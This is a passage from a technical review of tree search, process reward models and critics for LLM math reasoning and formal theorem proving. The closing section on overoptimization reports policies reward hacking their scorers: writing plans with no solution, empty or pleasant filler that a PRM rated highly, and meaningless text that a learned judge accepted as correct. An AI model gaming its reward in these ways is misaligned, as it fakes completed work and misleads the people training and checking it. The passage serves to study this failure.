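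Huang and colleagues reported accuracy and token counts for two kinds of search and two scores. One score came from a PRM, and the other was the policy's *confidence*, the average log-probability it assigned to its own tokens. Computing confidence requires no extra model.

| Policy, search and score | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens per problem | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
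| Llama3.1-8B, beam search, confidence | 57.0% | 11,900 | 6.7% | 35,970 |
| Llama3.1-8B, beam search, PRM | 59.3% | 8,130 | 8.9% | 20,820 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MCTS, confidence | 61.4% | 21,650 | 7.8% | 53,090 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MCTS, PRM | 63.0% | 17,630 | 8.9% | 33,460 |
| Qwen3-32B, beam search, confidence | 86.7% | 10,050 | 33.3% | 33,610 |
| Qwen3-32B, beam search, PRM | 86.3% | 10,070 | 33.3% | 35,680 |
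| Qwen3-32B, MCTS, confidence | 88.0% | 134,470 | 26.7% | 62,770 |
| Qwen3-32B, MCTS, PRM | 84.0% | 27,810 | 16.0% | 66,160 |

The PRM slightly raised accuracy and saved tokens for the weaker Llama policy. For the stronger Qwen policy, it did no better than confidence in beam search and did worse than confidence in MCTS, although it used far fewer tokens with MCTS on MATH-500. On AIME 2024, PRM-guided MCTS used almost twice as many tokens as beam search and solved half as many problems. Small differences on AIME mean little because it has only 30 problems.

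Much of the computation in these searches went into near-duplicate continuations. Huang and colleagues' method keeps fewer candidates and generates fewer continuations wherever possible next steps are very similar. With Qwen3-32B and confidence scores, it cut the MCTS token count on MATH-500 from 134,470 to 14,120, and accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.0%. Their main comparison doesn't include repeated independent sampling with the same number of tokens, so it doesn't show whether any of the searches do better than that.

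In *PRISM-MCTS*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) show how much the design of a search can matter. On AIME 2025, GPT-4.1-mini scored 49% and Qwen3-30B scored 53% with a single answer and no search. Both scored 20% with ReST-MCTS*, an earlier tree search guided by a PRM. With the team's own PRM-guided search, which shares lessons from high- and low-scoring steps across the tree, the models scored 53% and 63%. The main results don't include repeated sampling or a majority vote, so the gain over a single answer may come partly from making more attempts.

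The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues proposes a standard way to report the computation a search uses, so that readers can compare results across studies. It recommends tree search mainly for tasks with a reliable way to verify finished solutions, such as programming with unit tests.

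## Proof and program search with a formal checker

Answer matching works only on finished solutions, and unit tests need a program that runs. A proof assistant can check an incomplete proof, so a search for formal proofs gets exact feedback on every step without rollouts or a trained model. This feedback shows whether the steps so far are valid, but not whether they will lead to a complete proof. Some strong provers use a trained critic to estimate the latter, and others do well without one.

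### Valid steps that lead nowhere

A proof in Lean is usually a series of *tactics*, short commands that transform the current *goals*, which are the statements still to prove. If a tactic does not apply, Lean rejects it with an error message. Otherwise Lean prints the remaining goals, and the proof is complete when there are none.

Suppose the goal is "2 + 2 = 5 or 2 + 2 = 4". The tactic `left` chooses the first half as the one to prove. Lean accepts this, because a proof of either half would prove the whole statement, and the remaining goal becomes 2 + 2 = 5. The step is valid, but its value is zero under every policy. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) note in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* that such dead ends are frequent and can waste much of a search's budget, whereas a weak move in chess or Go need not lose the game. In Lean, as in the Game of 24, no later step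 can undo a bad choice, so the search must return to an earlier state.

Formal search is also easier because it can stop at the first proof the checker accepts. It needs no scorer to choose among finished solutions, and coverage is the natural measure of success. A bad score can waste time, but it can't make the search return an invalid proof, though the formal statement may still differ from what its author meant. Different partial proofs can also leave the same goals to prove, so a search can merge them and avoid repeating work.

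### An upper bound from the checker

*VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) is a version of MCTS that takes all its values from the checker. It writes programs in Dafny and Coq, which let a program include a specification and a proof that the code meets it. A finished program gets a value of +1 if the checker accepts it and −1 if not.

To evaluate a partial program $s$, the language model extends it until the checker can give a verdict. In Coq, this can happen after each command. In Dafny, the checker needs a complete unit such as a function, so the model may have to write several lines first. If $a$ is the added text, the estimated value is

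$$v(s) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s \oplus a \text{ passes so far,} \\ -1 & \text{if } s \oplus a \text{ fails.} \end{cases}$$

The search adds $s \oplus a$ to the tree only if it passes. A failure lowers the running average of $s$.

Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of $s$ under the best possible continuation, which is +1 if some completion passes and −1 if none does. This is solvability on a different scale. The paper's lemma states that the estimate is optimistic:

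$$v(s) \ge \mathbb{E}_{a}\bigl[V^*(s \oplus a)\bigr].$$

The proof has two cases. If $v(s) = +1$, the inequality holds because no value exceeds +1. If $v(s) = -1$, the extended program has already failed and no continuation can fix it, so $V^*(s \oplus a)$ is also −1. This argument bounds only the value of the one extension the model wrote. Other extensions it might have written could still succeed, so the inequality with an average on the right also needs an average over many sampled extensions on the left.

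The second case requires that a failed prefix can never be extended into a successful program. This is true when the checker examines complete units whose meaning later text can't change. It would be false in a language where a function can call one defined later, if the checker treated the missing definition as an error. The algorithm also returns −1 when the model reaches a length limit, even if the checker has found no error, and the lemma's proof does not cover that case.

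A single estimate contains little information, because every partial program that passes gets +1, including one that has just made a choice like `left`. Averages are more useful. A prefix averages 0.5 if three of the four extensions tried from it pass, and −0.5 if only one does. The search therefore favours prefixes from which the model tends to write valid code next, which is a short-range substitute for value. To keep good prefixes from running out of extensions, the search gives each one a "widen" option, with a starting value of 0, that asks the model for another extension.

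Brandfonbrener and colleagues rejected the two usual sources of value estimates, rollouts and a learned value function. Rollouts would take many compute-intensive calls to the language model, and a learned value function would take a lot of training data. They also objected that both are noisy, while the checker gives the ground truth, though only about whether the work so far passes.

VerMCTS tested its method on 15 new problems, nine in Dafny and six in Coq, with a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama. A typical problem asked for a binary search tree, an insertion function and proofs of two of its properties. Each method could generate up to 5,000 tokens per attempt. Averaged over the problems, VerMCTS succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than repeated sampling of whole programs. In Dafny its success rate was about four times that of repeated sampling, which never succeeded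 in Coq within the budget.

MCTS with rollouts came second, which suggests that reusing good beginnings helps even without checking them. But this comparison doesn't isolate the source of the values, because the rollout version also gave every prefix exactly three extensions and could not add more. The worst method showed the model the checker's error messages and asked it to try again. Every method failed on the same Dafny problem and the same three Coq problems. According to the paper, checking partial programs has limits in both languages. Dafny's verdicts come late because its checker waits for whole units. Coq's come early but cover only the steps so far, so they give little help with a long proof that needs planning.

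### What a critic adds

Lample and colleagues trained a critic to look further ahead. A tactic can split a goal into several subgoals, all of which need proofs. For example, induction leaves a base case and an induction step. The critic estimates the probability that the prover can prove each open subgoal, and the search multiplies the estimates:

$$v(g) = \prod_{c \,\in\, \text{subgoals of } g} v(c).$$

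If a goal has two subgoals with estimates of 0.9 and 0.5, its value is their product, 0.45. Multiplying the estimates assumes that the subgoals succeed or fail independently.

The critic learns from earlier searches. A goal gets a target of 1 if the search proved it and 0 if every tactic tried on it failed. Most goals fall into neither group because the search ran out of budget. In the main version, these unresolved goals get a "soft" target, the average value the search calculated for their most promising tactic. The "hard" version, which follows an earlier prover called GPT-f, gives them all 0.

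| Version | Metamath, validation | Metamath, test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with soft targets | 68.6% | 57.4% | 78.1% |
| Critic with hard targets | 67.6% | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| No critic | 64.8% | 52.2% | 65.6% |

Metamath is a proof system whose only rule is substitution, and Equations is a simple environment that Lample and colleagues built for proving identities. Without the critic, the system proved 52 fewer of the 1,000 theorems in the Metamath test set (5.2 percentage points) and 20 fewer of the 160 identities in Equations (12.5 points). On Equations, the hard critic did worse than no critic at all. They explain that treating every unresolved goal as hopeless is too pessimistic. Goals that needed more search than they received are labeled hopeless, and these are often the hard but provable goals for which guidance matters most. But on the Metamath test set, hard targets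 did as well as soft ones, so the harm depends on the environment.

The search without a critic gave every open goal a value of 0.5, so a partial proof with one open goal scored 0.5 and one with three scored 0.125. It therefore preferred partial proofs with fewer open goals. The ablation measures how much better a trained critic is than counting open goals. The provers also learned from the proofs they found during the experiment, and a weaker search finds fewer, so some of the drop in performance may come from a weaker policy.

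### Critics that measure distance

Later critics often estimate how far a state is from a finished proof. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trains its critic on preferences between pairs of states. In a successful proof, a state nearer the end should score higher than an earlier one. A state on the successful path should also score higher than a sibling (a state reached from the same parent by another tactic) if the search never finished a proof from that sibling. A successful path of ten states gives up to 45 pairs of the first kind. Pairs of the second kind rank an unresolved sibling below the state that led to a proof, without requiring a decision about whether the sibling is hopeless.

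The team tested the prover on miniF2F, a benchmark whose test set has 244 formal statements of competition problems. The baseline was best-first search, which ranked unexplored states by the average log-probability the policy gave to the tactics leading to them. In the alternative, half of the search attempts ranked states by the critic's scores instead.

| Search attempts per theorem | Policy probabilities only | Half of the attempts with the critic |
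|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| 64 | 59.2% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 59.4% | 65.9% |

The mixed search did better with 16 attempts than the baseline did with 256. Some of this gain may come from variety, since two different search orders can solve different theorems even if neither is better. Wu and colleagues report no results for the critic alone on this benchmark, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from variety and how much from the critic.

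During the collection of training data, proofs found with the critic averaged 4.44 steps, against 1.66 for ordinary best-first search. The two averages may cover problems of different difficulty, but the critic-guided search also found more long proofs on miniF2F. The baseline rarely found long proofs even though it ranked paths by average log-probability, which does not directly penalize length. Ranking by the sum would, because each tactic makes the total more negative, so a long path would tend to rank below a short one even if it were closer to a proof.

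Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *HUNYUANPROVER*, trained a critic to predict in stages how many proof steps remain. On a scale of one to eight, it first predicts which half contains the number, then which quarter, then the number itself. A distance of six becomes the sequence 2, 3, 6, for the second half, the third quarter and the sixth position. Similar distances usually share their early predictions, which are also easier to get right. With the same prover and search budget, replacing policy probabilities with this critic raised accuracy on miniF2F from 64.8% to 68.4%, or by nine theorems. An earlier version of the prover gained 2.9 points from the same change. The critic-guided search also found more long proofs, although it took more steps than necessary on some of the easiest theorems.

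The gain was similar in George, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LeanProgress*, who trained a small model to predict the remaining steps. They added its prediction to the policy's score:

$$C(s) = \alpha N(s) + (1 - \alpha) P(s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the log-probability of the tactics so far and $N(s)$ is lower when the model predicts more remaining steps. They tested it on theorems from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

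| Weight of the predicted distance, α | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 0 (policy probabilities only) | 41.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% |
| 1 (predicted distance only) | 18.5% |

The same predictor that added 3.8 points as a minor part of the score ruined the search when it was the whole score. In tests, it predicted the exact number of remaining steps 75.8% of the time, but its average error was 3.15 steps, so its wrong predictions missed by about 13 steps on average. A search that always extends the best-scoring state will extend any dead end that the predictor wrongly rates as close to a proof.

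The training data probably made such errors more likely. George and colleagues trained the predictor only on states from successful proofs, so it had no examples of dead ends and no label for them. After `left` in the earlier example, it would have to predict a number of steps for proving 2 + 2 = 5. The policy's probabilities help by making the search less likely to follow such a tactic. The accuracy test also used states from successful proofs, so it could not have revealed this weakness.

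### AlphaProof's value function

The best-known prover with a critic is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced after it had helped reach a silver-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the full method. A single network with 3 billion parameters reads the Lean state and outputs both proposed tactics and a value estimate, which guides a tree search modelled on AlphaZero.

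The value here is a distance instead of a probability of success. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so a state from which the agent needs five more tactics has a return of −5. When a tactic splits the proof into independent subgoals, the return is the lowest among them:

$$G(s) = \min_{c \,\in\, \text{subgoals of } s} G(c).$$

If a proof splits into two subgoals, one needing three tactics and the other five, the return at the split is −5, the minimum of −3 and −5, rather than their sum, −8. Hubert and colleagues call the sum more natural but use the minimum, which measures the longest branch of the proof. A proof that divides into many easy parts is therefore rated as easy, whereas the product of probabilities used in HyperTree Proof Search falls with each additional part.

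AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements, and its value function learned from the outcomes, which Lean checked. Earlier training on human-written proofs had given the value function initial estimates of difficulty. The value output has 64 bins, and its training loss has a weight of 0.001, compared with 1 for the policy loss (Hubert et al., supplement). The two losses may differ greatly in scale, so the small weight doesn't show that the value function matters little.

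The published results measure the performance of the whole agent. At the end of the main training, it solved about 30% of historical Olympiad problems with 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that rate even with far more search. The policy and the value function improved together, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

### A strong prover without a critic

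Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, showed that a prover can get very good results without a value function. The 7-billion-parameter system uses best-first search and scores a state $L$ steps from the start by

$$\frac{1}{L^{\alpha}}\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \log p(a_t \mid s_t).$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the score is the plain sum, which favours short paths. If the policy gives every tactic a probability of 0.5, a path of four tactics scores −2.8 and a path of sixteen scores −11.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores are −1.4 and −2.8, and with $\alpha = 1$ the two scores are equal. Adjusting for length lets the search reach long proofs without a model that recognizes them.

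The prover improved through repeated rounds of search and training. In each round, the team set aside theorems that a quick search could prove, so that the new training proofs came from harder ones. In a final stage, training raised the probability of the tactic that worked at each state along a successful proof, relative to one that Lean had rejected. This stage raised accuracy with 2,048 attempts only from 70.4% to 70.8%. It teaches the policy to avoid errors that Lean would catch anyway, so its main benefit is to save attempts.

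| Prover | Source of the search's scores | Maximum tactics per theorem | MiniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | policy probabilities | 4.9 million | 59.4% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | critic for half of the attempts | 4.9 million | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver | policy probabilities | 1.9 million | 64.8% |
| HunyuanProver | distance critic | 1.9 million | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | policy probabilities | 2.5 million | 70.8% |

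Combining the proofs from runs with three settings of $\alpha$ raised BFS-Prover's result to 72.95%. Xin and colleagues conclude that large-scale proving does not need value functions or MCTS. They add that a critic roughly doubles the number of model calls, because each state the search extends needs a score as well as a set of tactics.

This result is compatible with the gains from critics elsewhere. The HunyuanProver rows compare two searches with the same policy and show that a critic can improve a given prover. The last row comes from a prover with a different policy, training data and search budget. It shows that a better policy can help more than a critic. BFS-Prover might have improved further with a critic, but the published comparison does not include that test.

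The policy's probabilities also guide the search. A policy trained for many rounds on successful proofs gives higher probability to tactics that tend to lead to a proof, so it already captures some of what a critic would learn, and the critic has less to add. However, these probabilities compare tactics at a single state and do not directly compare states in different parts of the tree. A critic should help most with comparing those states.

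More computation can also replace some guidance, because best-first search only delays low-scoring valid states and never permanently discards them. BFS-Prover's accuracy rose by about 1.2 points each time the number of attempts doubled, so a critic that doubles the model calls should add at least that much to be worthwhile. InternLM2.5-StepProver's critic looks worthwhile by this test, since quadrupling the attempts in its ordinary search added only 0.2 points, while using the critic for half of the attempts added 6.5. BFS-Prover also improved when it combined three search settings, which suggests that some of the 6.5 points came from mixing search methods.

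The failures in these experiments come from critics with poor training targets or from searches that relied entirely on a critic. The hard critic on Equations learned to score unresolved goals as hopeless, and the LeanProgress predictor's training data contained no hopeless goals. Li and colleagues note that best-first search with a critic has no other guidance, so all the critic's errors affect the search.

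### Using everything that Lean reports

Most of these systems record only that a proof was rejected. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) also uses Lean's error message, the line where the proof failed, the valid steps before that line and the goal that remained there. The system needs no training. A general-purpose language model writes the proofs and, with a different prompt, acts as the critic.

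VERITAS first asks the model for five complete proofs. If Lean rejects them all, the search proceeds as follows:

1. It keeps the valid beginning of each rejected proof as a state, together with the goal Lean reports there.
2. A program tries to repair each rejected proof by replacing the failing step with standard automatic tactics.
3. The critic estimates the chance of completing each new state within a few steps, and the search drops those below 0.05.
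4. The search picks a state, balancing the critic's estimate against how often it has already tried that state.
5. The model writes six ways to finish the proof from there. Its prompt includes earlier failures with Lean's messages, and possibly useful theorems from Mathlib.
6. Lean checks all six at once, and the search repeats from the first step, usually for up to ten rounds.

One problem is to prove that any number above 10 that is both a square and a cube is at least 64. All five initial attempts failed at the same step, where an automatic tactic could not show that the cube root was below 4. Lean had accepted everything before that step, and the search continued from there. In the first round, the model proved the bound another way and finished the proof.

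VERITAS proved 212 of the 244 miniF2F test theorems (86.9%) with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 202 (82.8%) with GPT-6 Luna. The five initial samples alone proved 71.7% and 61.1%. The next table shows the results of removing one part at a time, with the cost of the model calls made during the search.

| Version | Haiku 5.5, solved | Cost | GPT-6 Luna, solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five samples, no search | 175 | | 149 | |
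| Search limited to one round | 204 | $0.24 | 189 | $0.42 |
| Full system | 212 | $0.77 | 202 | $1.36 |
| Without Lean's error messages | 208 | $0.63 | 197 | $1.54 |
| Without the tree of valid beginnings | 210 | $0.86 | 204 | $1.50 |
| Without the critic | 213 | $1.08 | 207 | $1.72 |

Most of the gain over sampling came from the first round. Ten of the 37 extra proofs with Haiku, and 17 of the 53 with Luna, required no new model calls because the program could complete a rejected proof by itself. Lean's error messages increased the number of theorems proved by four or five, although for Luna the difference was within the statistical uncertainty.

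The tree of valid beginnings mattered less than one would expect from the design. More than 40% of the extra proofs started from one of these beginnings, yet removing them changed the totals by only two theorems, in opposite directions for the two models, because the model could usually find another proof from the start. The trees averaged only three to five states, so Acharya and colleagues describe the search as more like a few rounds of informed rewriting than a deep search.

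The VERITAS study also rebuilt three earlier methods with the same models and initial samples. The strongest, an agent that writes one tactic at a time and reads Lean's output, proved 209 and 193 theorems but cost $2.32 and $3.47. With Haiku, VERITAS's lead of three theorems over this agent is small enough to be due to chance, so its lower cost is the clearer advantage. The study does not compare VERITAS with repeated sampling at equal cost. Going from one sample to five raised accuracy by 16 and 13 points, so more samples would probably have narrowed the gap.

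Error messages helped in these experiments, but in the VerMCTS study the method that relied on them did worse than plain sampling. Although the tasks and methods differ, the older model's weakness in Dafny and Coq probably explains much of the contrast, since a model must know a language fairly well to use its error messages.

On miniF2F, VERITAS comes close to the best published result listed in its paper, 88.9% by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model trained specifically for Lean. The listed results were obtained with different budgets and protocols. MiniF2F also has little room left to distinguish provers, since some of its statements are false as formalized. On 55 harder combinatorics problems, Haiku solved 10 with five samples per problem, and VERITAS solved 17.

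### Deciding which theorems deserve the budget

The critic in VERITAS did not increase the number of theorems proved. It is useful mainly for triage, which means deciding how much computation each theorem should get. Triage could save a lot of computation because failed searches use far more than successful ones. Wu and colleagues spent 21,364 days of processor time searching for proofs of about 82,000 statements, and 98.5% of it went to statements they never proved or disproved. In the later rounds, they used their critic to rank the unsolved statements and searched only the more promising half. They do not report how many provable statements this left out, and acknowledge that they lack a stable way to measure a critic's quality.

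A search can also allocate computation without a critic. During AlphaProof's training, Hubert and colleagues initially limited each problem to 250 simulations and raised the limit by 17% after every failure, so a problem reached the maximum of 16,000 after 27 failures. This rule wastes some computation on problems the system can't solve, but one bad prediction never causes a problem to be abandoned.

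VERITAS sets the number of search rounds once per theorem, after the five initial proofs have failed. Its critic takes the statement and the failed attempts and estimates the chance that the search will succeed. Theorems with an estimate below 0.1 get two rounds instead of ten.

| Critic's estimate | Haiku 5.5, solved | GPT-6 Luna, solved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 2 of 23 | 1 of 29 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5 of 11 | 7 of 14 |
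| 0.3 to 0.6 | 9 of 11 | 14 of 17 |
| 0.6 or above | 11 of 13 | 14 of 18 |

The low success rate in the first row is partly due to the smaller budget, but the earlier methods that Acharya and colleagues rebuilt proved at most two of these theorems with either model, even though they used their full budgets. The critic can therefore identify most hopeless cases, which is all that triage at a threshold of 0.1 requires. Its higher estimates are less informative, since theorems rated above 0.6 were no more likely to be solved than those rated between 0.3 and 0.6.

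Without the critic, the search cost 41% more with Haiku and proved one more theorem, and it cost 26% more with Luna and proved five more. Haiku's gain of one is within the variation between runs, which produced totals of 212, 213 and 214. For Luna, three runs of the full system proved 202, 203 and 204 theorems, so the 207 without the critic probably reflects a real loss from triage. The critic saved 36 cents with Luna, or about 7 cents for each of the five theorems lost. The search as a whole cost less than 3 cents for each theorem it added, so those five proofs were more expensive than average but still cheap. At these prices, someone who wanted as many proofs as possible would turn triage off, but triage would matter more with a more expensive model or a collection of mostly unprovable statements.

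This critic was not trained on the outcomes of earlier searches, but Acharya and colleagues suggest training it on the search logs. This might well help, as it did for Shan and colleagues' critic on informal mathematics.

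## When search or training exploits errors in the scorer

A search or training run that maximizes a score keeps whatever the scorer rates highest, including solutions it has overrated. Harder optimization finds more of these overrated solutions, as in the earlier example where the top-scored of 64 candidates was worse on average than the top-scored of eight. Researchers call this *overoptimization*, or *reward hacking* when a policy learns to do it in training. It affects checkers as well as learned scorers, because both make mistakes.

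### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied general instructions rather than reasoning problems, using reward models that learn which of two responses people prefer. Because human judgments were too expensive to collect in bulk, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true quality. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of responses, then optimized responses against a proxy's score and tracked how the large model scored them.

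They measured the amount of optimization by the *KL divergence* between the optimized policy and the original one, which is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. For best-of-N it is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d$ for its square root and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for constants that depend on the proxy and the method, the gain in true quality followed

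$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

In the first formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same divergence.

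The fall in quality requires errors other than ordinary noise, such as badly overrating rare responses. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, higher scores would still mean higher quality on average, though by less than the scores suggest. If quality and noise had equal variances, each extra point of score would bring half a point of quality on average.

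Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of training data can support. In their model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The data contain $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one problem. With a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can gain more than

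$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Optimization beyond $K \approx \ln(2pM)$ therefore brings no further gain and may reduce true quality. For best-of-N, the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the data, but raising $pM$ from 10,000 to 100,000 increases the upper bound on the gain by only about 11%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true quality, a curve of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation. The bound predicts a plateau but not how far quality falls afterward, which depends on the particular scorer's mistakes.

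The best-of-N results on mathematics from Li and colleagues are consistent with this, since larger samples more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They suggest that a reward model's training pairs cover only a narrow range of responses, so it has learned little about the unusual responses that turn up in a large sample.

### Step scores as a training reward

During training, a policy that earns a reward for an overrated pattern writes that pattern more often in the next batch and earns the reward again. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) examined this with a PRM trained on human labels. The PRM gives positive scores to steps it classifies as correct and negative scores to the others.

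Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onward. PURE instead gives the lowest score to every step up to and including the one that received it, and gives 0 to later steps. The example below uses invented scores and leaves out the baseline.

| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the solution | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
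| Continue planning | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Valid step that follows | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the sum, the planning steps earn high credit even though the solution fails, and ten more would raise the total by 8 without solving anything. Under the minimum, extra steps can never raise the score, and the failure counts against every step that led to it.

In training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sum led the policy to write plans and stop before the solution. These runs collapsed by step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Then, at about step 270, the PRM's scores rose sharply while the share of correct answers dropped. The policy had learned to write empty responses or irrelevant pleasantries, which the PRM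 scored highly.

Taking the minimum step score removes the reward for adding safe steps, but a policy can still gain by leaving out risky ones. In the table, a response that stopped after the two planning steps would have a minimum of 0.8, compared with −0.6 for the full attempt. The PRM scores each step from left to right without access to later steps, so it cannot penalize a response for omitting the solution.

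Adding answer-matching rewards on a tenth of the 8,000 training problems kept the PRM run as stable as one that used answer matching on every problem. Runs that used the PRM also needed about 30% as many steps as runs without it to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

The evidence for higher final accuracy is weaker. The mixed run averaged 53.3%, and training on checked answers alone averaged 48.3%. Almost all of that lead came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the mixed run scored 82.5% against 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the two runs' averages were within a point. With another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, the mixed run led by 3.8 points, and the gains were spread more evenly. Cheng and colleagues also report results from each run's best saved checkpoint. This overstates the accuracy of a method that later collapses, because someone without known answers could not tell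 when to stop training.

### Why a critic's errors do less harm

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, distinguish the source of the reward, which defines what training aims at, from the method that turns rewards into advantages. A PRM used as a reward changes the aim. A critic used only as a baseline does not, because its errors, however large, cancel on average. In symbols, with $b(s)$ for the number subtracted at prefix $s$,

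$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The first equality holds because $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$. Shan and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer critics to PRMs for assigning credit.

Suppose a model overrates every prefix that contains a certain confident phrase by 0.3. If the model is a PRM whose scores serve as rewards, this error rewards the policy for writing the phrase. The same error in a critic with $\lambda = 1$ does not, because the credit for writing the phrase is the final reward minus a prediction made before the phrase was written.

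The protection works only if the baseline does not depend on what the policy writes next. Cheng and colleagues tried a baseline that subtracted an average step score once per step, so solutions with more steps lost more. The policy learned to put its whole response into one step.

Bootstrapping, which means using later predictions in place of the final reward, also removes the protection. With $\lambda$ below 1, the prediction after the phrase becomes part of the credit for writing it. If the critic overrates all $n$ prefixes from the phrase to the end of the response by $e$, the generalized advantage formula adds

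$$(1 - \lambda^{n})\,e$$

to that credit. With $\lambda = 0.95$, $n = 100$ and $e = 0.3$, the bonus is 0.298, so almost the entire error becomes a reward.

Continued training also helps protect a critic from exploitation. As the policy starts to use the overrated phrase, the checker's verdicts on those responses enter the critic's training data and lower its predictions. A fixed PRM doesn't get this correction. This may be why VAPO could rely almost entirely on its critic to assign credit to early tokens and still reach 60% on AIME 2024. However, the correction can come too late, and Wen and colleagues' runs that relied on the critic alone for every problem stopped improving early.

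When a critic steers a search, nothing cancels its errors, and a new problem has no known answer to expose them. In beam search, for example, a prefix whose score is 0.3 too high can displace a better one.

### Correct answers that checkers reject

Answer matching fails mostly by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used matching programs on responses to problems from four training collections. GPT-4o supplied the reference judgments, which agreed closely with those of human annotators. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but the programs accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on a difficult collection. A program may fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours, for example. The programs rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder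 to match.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 responses that another matching program had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. The most common cause of these false rejections was ordinary words in the answer, followed by formatting and notation.

The 14% error rate is the share of correct responses that are rejected, while the 38.5% rate is the share of rejections that are mistaken. If 70 of 100 responses are correct and a program rejects 14% of those, it rejects about 10 correct responses along with the 30 wrong ones, so a quarter of its rejections are mistaken. That proportion grows as the policy improves.

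A policy has little to gain from exploiting such errors, but they slow training. Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, the program marked every response wrong for 50% of the problems, compared with only 35% for the language models. GRPO can learn nothing from a problem when every response to it is marked wrong. The lost problems were often hard ones that the policy had just begun to solve.

### A more lenient judge

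A learned judge can recover some of these answers. When the matching program rejected a response, Huang and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter language model compare it with the known answer. In GRPO training, this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and took about 26% more time.

They then fine-tuned the judge for this task. On a fixed test of rejected responses, it identified 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of those it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But it was worse as a source of rewards. After about 450 training steps, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single symbol or a stretch of meaningless text, which the judge accepted as a correct answer. The run's best checkpoint scored 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% from matching alone.

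In a separate test, the untrained judge also accepted such answers in more than a fifth of trials, although no policy had exploited it in training. Larger judges usually made this mistake less often, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics still made it 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size.

Judges that give a verdict without writing their reasoning did much better. One with 3 billion parameters accepted almost none of the bad answers, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout a training run. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can steer a judge's written reasoning. Writing an analysis made PRMs much better at finding errors in ordinary solutions, so the design that is more accurate on fixed tests may also be easier to exploit. The evidence on exploitation comes from only a few judges, which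 also differed in their training data.

### Wrong solutions that checkers accept

The 99% precision of answer matching applies only to the final answer. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, with the PRM's rewards doubled, long and repetitive responses began to receive credit for correct answers. Training collapsed within five updates. Scoring such responses as wrong did not help much, because the policy began producing repetition that the filter could not detect.

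Unit tests can accept incorrect programs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the tests in two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP, and ran them on much more extensive tests. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded them down to whole numbers passed, because the original tests contained no decimals.

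Such errors put a cap on repeated sampling. Suppose a policy writes programs until one passes. If a sample is correct with probability $r$, the tests accept every correct program, and they catch a wrong one with probability $s$, then the program that finally passes is correct with probability

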